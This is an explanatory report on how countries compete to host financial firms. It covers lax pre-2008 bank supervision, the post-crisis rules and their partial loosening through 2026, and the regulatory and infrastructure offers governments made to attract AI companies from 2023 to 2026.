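In most of these cases the parent company's home country bore the cost, because its government was unwilling to let the parent collapse. American taxpayers took on the risks of AIG's London unit. British taxpayers paid for some of Ireland's bad lending, because RBS put about £15 billion into Ulster Bank, its subsidiary on the island of Ireland, after heavy property losses. Icesave was the exception, because Iceland could not afford to support its banks and the host countries did not want their own savers to lose money.

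A hub's incentives therefore depend on whose firms it attracts. A country that hosts foreign-owned subsidiaries, as Ireland did with Depfa, collects jobs and tax while the parent's government carries much of the risk. The hub has little financial reason to scrutinize them closely, and the parent's government may not know enough to do so. A country whose own banks grow large, like Britain with RBS, ends up insuring their business worldwide. It bears a large share of any losses, so it ought to supervise them strictly.

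Britain supervised its banks lightly even though its taxpayers stood to lose heavily if they failed, and Ireland did the same with Anglo Irish Bank. If governments had loosened supervision only when foreigners would pay, both countries would have been far more careful. Their governments mostly did not expect to pay anything. A low local share of losses may encourage lax supervision, but these cases show that a high share does not prevent it.

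### Did stricter supervisors do better?

The Turner Review's comparison of American and British staffing also covered Spain and Canada. The FSA found that supervision was considerably more intensive in the United States and Spain than in Britain. American examiners went through individual loan files inside the banks. Canada's approach was closer to Britain's, with far fewer supervisors per bank and less checking of individual transactions. Canada and Spain had so far come through the crisis better than the United States and Britain, so Turner thought the style of supervision was not clearly correlated with success.

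That was in March 2009. Spain's savings banks needed a European-funded rescue three years later, so its row has to change:

| Country | Supervision | Turner's view in 2009 | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensive | Failures | Failures |
| Spain | Intensive | Relatively successful | Failures |
| Canada | Lighter | Relatively successful | Successful |
| United Kingdom | Lighter | Failures | Failures |

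The correction strengthens Turner's point that intensive supervision is not enough, but one country's success does not show that a light touch works better. Turner also had an interest in the outcome, because he was arguing that the FSA could improve without copying the expensive American model. Counting examiners is a crude measure too, since it does not show whether anybody acted on what they found. The FSA's few supervisors spotted RBS's property lending and left it alone, and a hundred more with the same philosophy might have done the same.

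Spain had been admired for dynamic provisioning, which made banks build up reserves in good years against loans that had not yet gone bad. Turner thought this might explain Spain's relative success. The reserves did absorb some early losses, but they were much too small for the size of the property collapse.

Larger studies help a little. *Bank Regulation and Supervision around the World*, a 2012 World Bank paper by Čihák, Demirgüç-Kunt, Martínez Pería and Mohseni-Cheraghlou, used the bank's worldwide survey of regulators to compare countries that had suffered a banking crisis with countries that had not. It found that crisis countries had defined capital less strictly and had lower actual capital ratios. They had also restricted banks' activities outside ordinary banking less, treated bad loans more leniently and given private investors weaker incentives to monitor banks.

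This supports the view that loose regulation contributed to the crisis. But the crisis countries were mostly rich, with large banks that had bought American mortgage securities or borrowed heavily from abroad. A poorer country with the same rules might have avoided a crisis if its banks had done neither. The survey also records what the rules allow better than it records how firmly supervisors apply them, which matters most for judging a light touch.

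Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, compared the share returns of large banks from July 2007 to December 2008 with the banks' finances before the crisis and the regulation in their home countries. Banks with less borrowing did better, and dependence on short-term market funding made banks fragile. Differences in national regulation were mostly unrelated to performance, though large banks did better where the law restricted their activities more. Stronger formal powers for supervisors did not predict better returns.

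Share prices are an imperfect measure of the public cost, because a rescue can protect shareholders as well as depositors. National averages can also hide important decisions, such as the FSA's refusal to cap RBS's lending. Still, a study designed to find the effects of regulation found few, and the strongest influences were how much the banks themselves had borrowed and for how long.

Several countries with no particular ambition to host foreign finance also had to rescue banks. Germany rescued IKB, a lender to medium-sized companies, and several state-owned banks besides Hypo Real Estate. Citigroup needed $45 billion in capital from the American government, even though examiners worked on its premises. Light supervision cannot fully explain a crisis that hit banks under many kinds of supervision.

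Light supervision does seem to have made some failures worse. The case is strongest in Iceland, where supervisors did not know who the banks' largest borrowers were, though no international rule stopped them from finding out. In Britain the evidence is mixed. Weak capital and liquidity rules would have left RBS fragile under any supervisor, but a more assertive one could have limited its property lending. In Ireland supervisors could have restrained the lending of a handful of domestic banks, and the main puzzle is why they did not. Only Iceland offers much evidence that a government's wish to make its country a financial centre drove the growth of the banks that failed.

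### What a fixed limit did that a supervisor did not

Turner thought Canada's mortgage rules and its leverage ratio might explain its success better than its style of supervision. Canada normally let a bank's total assets, with no risk weights, reach 20 times its capital, so $100 of assets needed at least $5 of capital. The table compares this limit with the risk-weighted 8% requirement, for a bank holding only one kind of asset.

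| $100 of | Needed under the 8% rule | Needed under Canada's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business loans | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Home mortgages | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Highly rated securities with a 20% weight | $1.60 | $5.00 |

A bank had to satisfy both the risk-weighted requirement and the leverage ratio. For business loans the leverage ratio made no difference, because the risk-weighted requirement was already higher. For highly rated securities it more than tripled the capital required, which made the kind of assets that Citigroup and RBS accumulated much less attractive. Turner believed the leverage ratio had limited Canadian banks' trading books in this way.

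Canada also required government-backed insurance on mortgages when the buyer's deposit was less than 20% of the price. Only about 2.5% of Canadian mortgages were subprime, compared with about 20% of new American ones at the peak in 2006.

These limits had practical advantages over a supervisor's judgement. They did not depend on anyone predicting a crash, and they applied just as firmly in good years, when RBS was earning the FSA's trust and lighter supervision. A chief executive could not get them softened by objecting to a draft letter. Nobody at the regulator had to decide that a profitable bank's strategy was wrong, a decision that is hard for a junior official to defend when ministers are praising the bank.

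Canada had other strengths, however. *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?*, by the IMF economists Ratnovski and Huang (2009), concluded that one of the main reasons was the larger share of deposits in the banks' funding. A few large banks with branches across the country also dominated the market, and foreign competitors struggled to challenge them, so they could make good profits without taking the risks that Northern Rock took to grow. Part of Canada's safety may therefore have come from keeping outsiders away, which is awkward for any country that wants to be a hub.

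Banks can also get round fixed limits by relabelling what they hold. American commercial banks already had a leverage ratio, and Citibank avoided it by keeping conduits off its books. The big American investment banks, including Lehman, did not have the same limit. In Canada, the market froze in August 2007 for about C$32 billion of commercial paper sold by conduits that the large banks had not set up. Capital rules had encouraged weak guarantees that paid out only if the whole market seized up, and the banks that had given them mostly refused to pay. The investors, who included pension funds and ordinary savers, had to wait years for their money, and some lost part of it.

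Iceland's banks met the 8% capital requirement on paper with money they had lent to their own shareholders. A fixed limit means supervisors don't have to judge a bank's strategy, but someone still has to check that the figures are real. Canada's supervisors had less to do than Britain's, partly because Canada's rules left less to their discretion. Hub governments that offered firms both flexible rules and light supervision employed some of the fewest supervisors, although they needed the most capable ones.

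## 2009 to 2026: tighter rules, and the return of competitiveness as a goal

In June 2009 Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, said it would put less emphasis on keeping London competitive with other financial centres. He said regulators in many countries had thought too much about how attractive their home markets were to the industry, and bank supervision had suffered. He thought a crisis cost so much that the competitive advantage would have to be "extremely strong" to justify the risk. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009) quotes his remarks from the Financial Times. The Tax Justice Network, the campaign group that wrote the commentary, welcomed them but complained that Turner seemed to weigh only Britain's gains against Britain's losses.

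That summer he told the magazine Prospect that the FSA had to be "very, very wary" of making London's competitiveness a major aim. Euro2day's *Regulating the City*, a reprinted Financial Times editorial, agreed with him. One reply in Prospect called his criticism of the industry "a form of national economic suicide", since finance brought in net exports of about 3% of national output. Firms mostly made a narrower complaint. Risk.net's *FSA: Financial firms worried about UK going it alone* reported that they had told the FSA they wanted international rules, because Britain would harm the City by acting alone.

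### What Parliament changed

The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished the FSA. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, three bodies took over in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also at the Bank, looks for risks that build up across the whole system, which nobody at the FSA had been assessing together.

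The split directly addressed one of the FSA's failings. Customer scandals had left its board little time to discuss the soundness of banks. Parliament also removed the UK's competitive position from the list of matters that regulators had to consider. It was one item on a long list, and the effect of removing it is as hard to measure as the effect of including it had been.

Punishing individual bankers had proved very difficult. The FSA took no action against Fred Goodwin over RBS, and a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained in 2013 of an "accountability firewall" that let executives blame collective decisions. The senior managers regime, which began in March 2016, requires each top banker to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulators can penalise them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.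 Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016, before it took effect.

Ring-fencing took longer. An independent commission proposed it in 2011, Parliament passed the law in 2013, and the rules took full effect on 1 January 2019. Banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits had to put them in a separate company with its own board, and with capital that the group's investment bank could not draw on. This was meant to let the authorities keep current accounts and payments running if the rest of a group failed.

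Ring-fencing would not have stopped much of what went wrong in 2008. Northern Rock had no investment bank, and RBS lost more on ordinary loans, which a ring-fenced bank may make, than on credit trading. The argument for ring-fencing is that it makes a bank's failure easier to handle.

### What changed between countries

Turner told a bankers' conference in June 2009 that excellent supervision was necessary but would not prevent future crises without radical changes to the rules (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Chairman Tells Bankers Radical Changes In Regulation Essential*, 2009). Most of the new rules came from the Basel Committee. Its 2010 agreement, Basel III, required banks to hold more and better capital, added a capital buffer that regulators can raise in a boom and release in a slump, and introduced an international leverage ratio like the one Canada already had.

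It also brought in the first global rules on liquidity, an area the FSA had neglected. A bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. It must assume that lenders such as other banks will withdraw all funding that falls due in that time, but that only about 5% of the most stable insured deposits will leave. A hypothetical bank funded by £70 billion of such deposits needs £3.5 billion of liquid assets. If it replaces £20 billion of them with market borrowing due within the month, it needs £22.5 billion. This makes it much more expensive to grow the way Northern Rock did.

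In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators, replacing a smaller forum. Its first chairman was Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, who had appeared at the FSA's conference on the Turner Review the month before (Draghi 2009). The Board publishes a list of the world's most important banks, which must hold extra capital. It also reviews whether members have done what they agreed, but it cannot force them to.

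The G20 also wanted a supervisory college for every major cross-border bank, where its home and host authorities meet to share information and plan for trouble. Colleges cannot make up for a weak home supervisor. AIG had one from 2006, but the Office of Thrift Supervision, which convened it, thought AIG's swaps were outside its authority.

The EU built a firmer system of supervision, with new European authorities from 2011 and, from 2014, direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks by the European Central Bank. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Chairman Outlines Factors For Successful European Regulation* (2009) reports what Turner told a Brussels audience such plans would need to succeed.

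Britain also began to rely less on foreign banks' home authorities than it had with Icesave. The PRA generally expects a foreign bank to set up a subsidiary if its British branch takes more than about £100 million of instant-access deposits from households and small companies. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, turned its London branch into a subsidiary in August 2022. When the parent failed in March 2023, a branch would have failed with it, but the Bank of England was able to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and neither depositors nor taxpayers lost money.

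### Did London lose business?

The best long record of London's position is the BIS survey of currency and derivatives trading, which central banks conduct every three years, in April. The derivatives in the table are over-the-counter interest-rate contracts, which firms trade directly with each other to insure against, or bet on, changes in interest rates. All shares are approximate.

| April of | UK share of currency trading | UK share of interest-rate derivatives |
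|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 35% | 43% |
| 2010 | 37% | 47% |
| 2013 | 41% | 49% |
| 2016 | 37% | 39% |
| 2019 | 43% | 50% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% |
| 2025 | 38% | 50% |

London had a larger share of both markets in 2025 than before the crisis. BIS (2025) put world currency trading at $9.6 trillion a day, and the Bank of England (2025) put the British part at $4.745 trillion. Dividing the two gives 49%, but this overstates the British share because the national figures count a deal between dealers in two countries once in each country, while the world total counts it only once. FinanceFeeds' *London Extends Lead in FX and Rates Trading, BIS Triennial Survey Finds* attributes London's lead to deep markets, electronic infrastructure and the time zone, much the same list as in 2007.

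The timing helps to separate the effects of regulation from those of Brexit. Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, two months after that year's survey, and left the single market at the end of 2020. Nearly all the tightening had happened by April 2019, when Britain still had full access to the European market and London's share of currency trading was the highest in the table. London's share fell between 2019 and 2022, when British rules barely tightened but Britain lost that access. Even this fall may be due more to Asia than to Brexit, since Singapore's share has risen from under 6% in 2007 to nearly 12%.

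The dip in derivatives in 2016 had another cause. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, so trading in dollar contracts jumped, and much of that trading takes place in New York.

Brexit did move some business. On the first trading day of 2021, most of London's trading in EU companies' shares moved to Amsterdam, Paris and other EU cities, because EU law required EU investors to trade them on venues the EU recognised, and it had not recognised London's. But the EU let its banks keep using London's clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives contract, and most of that business stayed. Both outcomes depended on whether the EU accepted British firms, not on British rules on bank capital.

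The survey is a limited test of whether strict rules drive firms away. Basel III also applied in New York and Singapore, so even if it raised costs, it would not have shifted business from one centre to another. Only Britain's stricter additional rules could have done that, and the largest of these, ring-fencing, mostly concerns domestic banking. Currency dealing also uses little capital, so a study of where banks booked large loan portfolios might have found a bigger effect.

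London lost ground in company listings. By 2021 it had about 40% fewer listed companies than in 2008, and in 2023 the British chip designer Arm chose to list in New York. New York's law was strict too, so Arm's choice fits the earlier finding that large companies do not mind strict rules if investors pay more for their shares. The FCA loosened the UK listing rules in 2024.

### Competitiveness comes back

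Brexit ended London's automatic access to EU markets, which gave ministers a reason to change course. It also let Parliament rewrite rules that had come from Brussels. In December 2022 the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced the Edinburgh Reforms, a package that included a review of the senior managers regime. In October 2023 the regulators scrapped the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses, which had applied since 2014. They argued that banks had responded to the cap by raising salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year.

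The most important change was in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Since August 2023 the PRA and the FCA have had a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly its financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term. This is a stronger legal duty than the one before the crisis, when the 2000 Act only required the FSA to "have regard" to competitiveness. It also has limits that the earlier duty lacked, since the regulators may pursue it only while advancing their main objectives and must keep to international standards.

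Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor from 2024, pushed further. In November 2024 she wrote to the FPC asking where finance could do more for growth. At the Mansion House in July 2025 she said regulation in too many areas was a "boot on the neck" of business, and launched a Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy. Blair had made a similar complaint in 2005, but by 2025 the law governing the regulator supported her position.

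### The case for less capital, and against

In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for system-wide Tier 1 capital requirements from around 14% to around 13% of risk-weighted assets. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), it did so because banks' average risk weights had fallen since the committee first judged the right level in 2015, some banks had become less important to the system, and new Basel rules, due in January 2027, would measure risk better. The committee thought British requirements were broadly similar to the euro area's and, after adjusting for differences in method, lower than America's.

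The fall in risk weights reduces capital by itself, even without a cut in the requirement. To illustrate with invented weights, a bank whose loans have an average weight of 40% needs £5.60 of capital for every £100 it lends if the requirement is 14%. If the average weight falls to 35% and the requirement to 13%, it needs £4.55, or 19% less. This is harmless if the loans really are safer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) found some evidence that they are, but also growth in complex and opaque lending, where the leverage ratio is especially useful because it ignores risk weights.

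But the FPC also proposed easing the leverage ratio in that July 2026 paper. In 2019 it raised the normal level of its countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2% and lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate, but it forgot to lower the leverage requirement too. The table shows the old and proposed requirements for a bank that lends only in Britain and has a 2% buffer because of its importance to the financial system.

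| Capital needed for each £100 of lending | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | £3.25 | £3.00 |
| General buffer | none | £0.25 |
| Countercyclical buffer | £0.70 | none |
| Systemic buffer | £0.70 | £1.00 |
| Total | £4.65 | £4.25 |

The reduction is larger for this bank than for most, since the FPC expects an average of about 0.2 percentage points across the large banks. Part of it is reasonable because it corrects an oversight. Regulators can also release the new general buffer in a downturn more easily than they can lower a minimum, so banks could keep lending while they absorb losses.

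The review ended in November 2026. The PRA will consult on cutting requirements for the largest domestically focused banks from 13.6% to 13% on average. According to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), this would help release an estimated £175 billion of lending capacity. Banks would not have to lend any of it, and they paid £9.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026.

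The Bank's own evidence gives the growth argument little support. In December 2025 the FPC agreed that low investment in Britain was mainly due to factors other than financial regulation, and in July 2026 its paper found that bank capital had not materially held back lending. Any benefit would therefore come mainly through slightly cheaper borrowing. Some respondents expected most of the money to go to shareholders. Others answered that banks could reinvest more of their profits in business growth, and that larger payouts would support the economy and make Britain more attractive to investors.

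Critics also told the Bank that 13% is towards the lower end of academic estimates of the best level, and that it was relying too much on being able to wind up a failing bank in an orderly way. In recent episodes abroad, some governments had intervened heavily outside those procedures. Supporters replied that British banks had come through the pandemic and the Bank's stress tests comfortably. The Bank announced the July reforms while reporting growing economic risks (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

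It did so again in November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that several weaknesses might cause trouble at once, and that the complex, circular financing of AI investment was tying markets together. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) quotes the FPC as saying, "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability". Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds the FPC's reasoning that a bank with less capital could lose the market's confidence sooner after a loss, which would push up borrowing costs. The FPC and the PRA nonetheless plan to propose measures in 2027 to discourage banks from holding more capital than they must.

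### Ring-fencing and senior managers in late 2026

In 2025 the chief executives of four of the five ring-fenced groups, all except Barclays, asked Reeves to abolish ring-fencing. She kept it but promised reform. That February the government had already raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion, following a 2022 independent review that concluded ring-fencing made banks more resilient but its rules were too rigid.

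HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) proposes a "New Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks do otherwise prohibited business worth up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk. The Treasury thinks this could unlock £80 billion of financing. It argues that growing companies have to leave the ring-fenced bank when they need more complicated products, and then pay more because market funding costs more than retail deposits. The consultation closed on 8 September. According to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026), the PRA also wants to drop its rules on services that a ring-fenced bank shares with the rest of its group, because it thinks other rules now cover the risk.

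The Treasury also wants to move much of the detail from statute into the PRA's rulebook, which it says will let the rules keep up with markets. Parliament would have to approve the transfers. After that, the PRA, which has a competitiveness objective, could relax the details without a new law. It could tighten them just as easily, but the industry is likely to ask only for looser rules.

The regulators published their first changes to the senior managers regime on 22 April 2026. A bank that unexpectedly lost a senior manager used to need approval for a replacement within 12 weeks, and the FCA now requires it only to apply within that time. This seems sensible, since meeting the old deadline depended partly on how fast the regulator worked. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* also proposes faster decisions.

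The second phase goes further. The overall aim is to halve the regime's burden, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the government would require advance approval for fewer senior jobs and remove from statute both the certification of less senior staff and the requirements for statements of responsibility. Regulators could write their own versions of these rules, but the statements stop an executive from claiming that somebody else was responsible for a decision.

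Both sets of changes depend on a new Financial Services and Markets Bill. On 27 November 2026, it had passed the Lords and was at committee stage in the Commons (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). Peers had objected that the bill ended the Lords' oversight of the regulators, as Norman reported in June (*Peers round on Labour for 'eliminating' financial watchdog oversight*, 2026). Their complaint has some force because the bill also gives the regulators more discretion.

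In the autumn Budget, however, the new chancellor, John Healey, temporarily raised the surcharge on bank profits to 6%, according to Law360's *UK Gov't To Temporarily Raise Bank Surcharge To 6%*. He wanted the revenue for spending, and a tax does little to restrain risk.

### How long each restraint lasted

The restraints mostly held for about ten years.

| Restraint | Took effect | First eased | Years |
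|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to consider competitiveness | April 2013 | August 2023 | 10 |
| Cap on bankers' bonuses | January 2014 | October 2023 | 10 |
| Capital benchmark of around 14% | 2015 | December 2025 | 10 |
| Senior managers regime | March 2016 | April 2026 | 10 |
| Ring-fencing | January 2019 | February 2025 | 6 |

The regularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five decisions are closer to one observation than to five. One country made them all within three years, under the same few chancellors and with the same weak productivity growth. The intervals also depend on the starting date. The first easing came 15 to 18 years after the autumn of 2008, but ring-fencing lasted 11 years if the count begins with the 2013 Act.

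Britain therefore fits the claim that rules tighten after a crisis and later loosen, but so far the loosening has been small. Before the crisis, the international minimum for Tier 1 capital was 4%, with a much weaker definition of capital. The later benchmark of 14% was ten percentage points higher, so the cut to 13% undoes about a tenth of the increase. The benchmark includes buffers, so it is not quite comparable with the earlier minimum, but the difference is far too small to change the conclusion.

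The United States moved faster, tightening bank rules in 2010 and relaxing them in 2018. The 2018 law raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that lower standards and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. It also blamed the bank's managers, who had put much of their depositors' money into long-dated, government-backed bonds that lost value when interest rates rose.

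## 2023 to 2026: how countries compete for AI firms

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability) to AI in their own fields, with no new regulator or law. Ministers hoped this restraint would make Britain a good place to build AI companies. Other governments have since made their own offers, and few rely on light rules alone.

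### What governments offer

Most hub strategies for AI combine several of the following.

| Inducement | Example |
|---|---|
| Lighter rules | Japan's AI law of 2025, which contains no fines |
| Regulatory sandboxes | British plans for trials in which ministers can suspend laws |
| Electricity and sites | Britain's AI Growth Zones, with faster planning and grid connections |
| Chips | The United Arab Emirates' deal to import American processors |
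| Copyright exceptions | Japan and Singapore |
| Visas | Long-term "golden visas" in the Emirates |
| Public money | EU support for giant data centres |

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. The FCA opened the first one for financial firms in 2016, and regulators around the world copied it. Some sandboxes only give companies advice about existing rules, while others relax the rules during the test.

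Only some of these offers change the law. An exemption lets a company do something that would otherwise expose it to a fine or a lawsuit. Terms like "pro-innovation" and "AI-friendly" give no such protection, though a company may take them as a hint about how strict supervisors will be.

Copyright is one example of the difference. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, mostly without asking the owners. British law lets people copy works for data analysis only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government proposed to let commercial developers copy works too, unless the owner opted out. Musicians and writers protested, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer preferred that option, so British developers did not get the exemption.

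The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court decided that the finished model was not an infringing copy. The ruling suggests that a company can train a model under another country's copyright law and sell it in Britain, much as banks before 2008 booked a loan in one office and managed it from another. Stability may have trained abroad simply because the computers were there.

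### Britain: a law promised and dropped

ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had already made the white paper look dated. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how Britain then set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, but left the development of frontier models unregulated. The institute, since renamed AISI, could test models only if their developers agreed.

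Labour promised to close this gap. Its first King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, came in July 2024 and pledged to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models, according to BusinessCloud, but there was no bill. GZERO Media cites a technology executive who suspects that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative", and adds that departments can put forward only a limited number of bills in each session. Either reason would be enough to explain the delay.

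The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* followed in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the government's request, and the government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Most concerned supply, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, special zones for data centres, and help with recruiting researchers from abroad. Clifford also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. He suggested that if this did not work, ministers might empower a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". That goes further than anything Parliament asked of the FSA, which only had to have regard to competitiveness.

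Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who courted AI companies at Mansion House, also warned a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A year after Labour took office, the government had not published even a consultation on its promised AI law, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2026). Ministers would instead rely on existing online safety law, an amendment about child abuse images, and AISI's voluntary testing.

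The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill either, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called "conspicuous in its absence". It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would give regulators a clearer legal mandate to prioritise economic growth without undermining their core functions. It would also create sandboxes across the whole economy. The government's briefing notes (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026) describe live trials in which existing laws "can be modified or suspended" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). The notes cite Singapore, Canada and the FCA's scheme as models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

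This would be a real exemption, but it would do little for companies that build frontier models. A sandbox can suspend only existing rules, and no British law specifically governs how a developer trains a frontier model or uses it internally. Companies that apply AI in heavily regulated fields, such as medicines or shipping, are the ones that stand to gain.

### Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

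Japan's government says it wants the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that has the government draw up a national plan and asks companies to cooperate with it. Officials can investigate abuses and give advice, but the law gives them no power to fine anyone.

Japan made its bigger concession to developers earlier. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including a company, to copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the work itself. The copying must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and in 2024 the government's cultural agency advised that training a model specifically to reproduce particular works might not qualify. But developers can rely on this right in court, which the British offer never allowed them to do.

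Singapore has had a similar exception since 2021. A developer must have lawful access to the works, but copyright owners cannot remove the right by contract. For AI in general, Singapore relies on existing laws, voluntary frameworks and guidance for particular industries. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in Singapore and Hong Kong* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the emphasis shifted towards practical controls such as testing, oversight of AI in finance and governance of AI agents. This tightening fits Singapore's pitch to companies, which is that they can show there that their AI is trustworthy. But Singapore is short of land and power, and it paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

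The United Arab Emirates has much more land and energy than Singapore. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, it announced plans for a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI is to use part of the first gigawatt. State-linked investors supply much of the money, and residents pay no personal income tax. A 2018 law lets the cabinet grant temporary licences to test technologies that existing law does not cover.

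The campus depends on American chips, which need American export licences. The Commerce Department approved a first large batch for the Emirates in November 2025. A hub like this can offer energy, money and easy permits, but another government can halt its growth by withholding chips, a risk London did not face before 2008.

### Delay in Brussels and a fight in Washington

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a market-access rule. Its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission had also been trying to cut red tape since Mario Draghi reported in 2024 that Europe was losing ground to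 America and China.

The delay gives a company selling recruitment software a 16-month exemption. It does much less for a developer like OpenAI, whose duties as a maker of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and stayed in place.

In the United States, the argument was over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules for AI. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and supporters said that America would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination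 by automated systems. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override many state laws.

By the end of that spring, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so developers had the president's support but still had to follow state laws. America's motive also differed from Britain's and Singapore's, because it already hosted most of the leading developers and wanted them to stay ahead of China.

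| Place | What the law gave developers by spring 2026 | What was still a plan or a slogan |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No duties specific to frontier models | Trials that suspend laws |
| Japan | A broad right to train on copyrighted works, and an AI law without fines | Being the easiest country for AI |
| Singapore | A right to train on works lawfully obtained | Being the trusted place for AI |
| Emirates | Temporary licences for new technology | Most of the five-gigawatt campus |
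| EU | The prospect of a later start for high-risk duties | Most of the new public data centres |
| US | No new federal exemption | A national law overriding the states |

### Hubs that sell certainty

Some governments have tried to attract AI companies with strict or predictable law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced systems. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the models, and Europeans lost access until the ban ended a few weeks later. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to the European Commission, urging the EU to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment", offering legal certainty, market access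 and capital.

Pröll thought European law would suit Anthropic because it puts safety ahead of speed. "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The Decoder thought the plan unrealistic because Anthropic is a patriotic company and the Trump administration would probably retaliate. Pröll did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or a new headquarters. Anthropic already had access to the European market. The promise of legal certainty came a month after the EU agreed to change the dates in its main AI law.

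Matthias Mieves, a German member of parliament, had a similar idea. DW reports that after Anthropic refused demands from the US government, he suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a new base for the company and European pension funds as investors. Experts DW consulted were sceptical.

The main weakness of such invitations, according to Toma's *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), is that a company can move its head office and staff to Europe and still need American chips and cloud providers. The United States also controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power. Washington could use any of these to put pressure on the company. The EU wants to build up to seven giant data centres and raise at least €30 billion for them, but Vienna was not among the chosen sites, according to Kurier's *Wien geht bei Europas KI-Gigafabriken leer aus* (2026). The Austrian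 government still hopes to make the city a centre for AI regulation and security research (Vindobona, *Austria and AI Governance*, 2026), which would need far less electricity than a giant data centre.

In Hong Kong, the case for high standards comes mostly from commentators. Thuppahis' *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* (2026) proposes that the city use the reputation of its common-law system to become a centre for mediation and arbitration of AI disputes, and set standards on consumer rights and liability. Tong's *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling* (2026) describes an opportunity for the city to act as a bridge between the American and Chinese systems. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) puts more weight on patent law, insurance and legal advice for Chinese founders who want to expand abroad.

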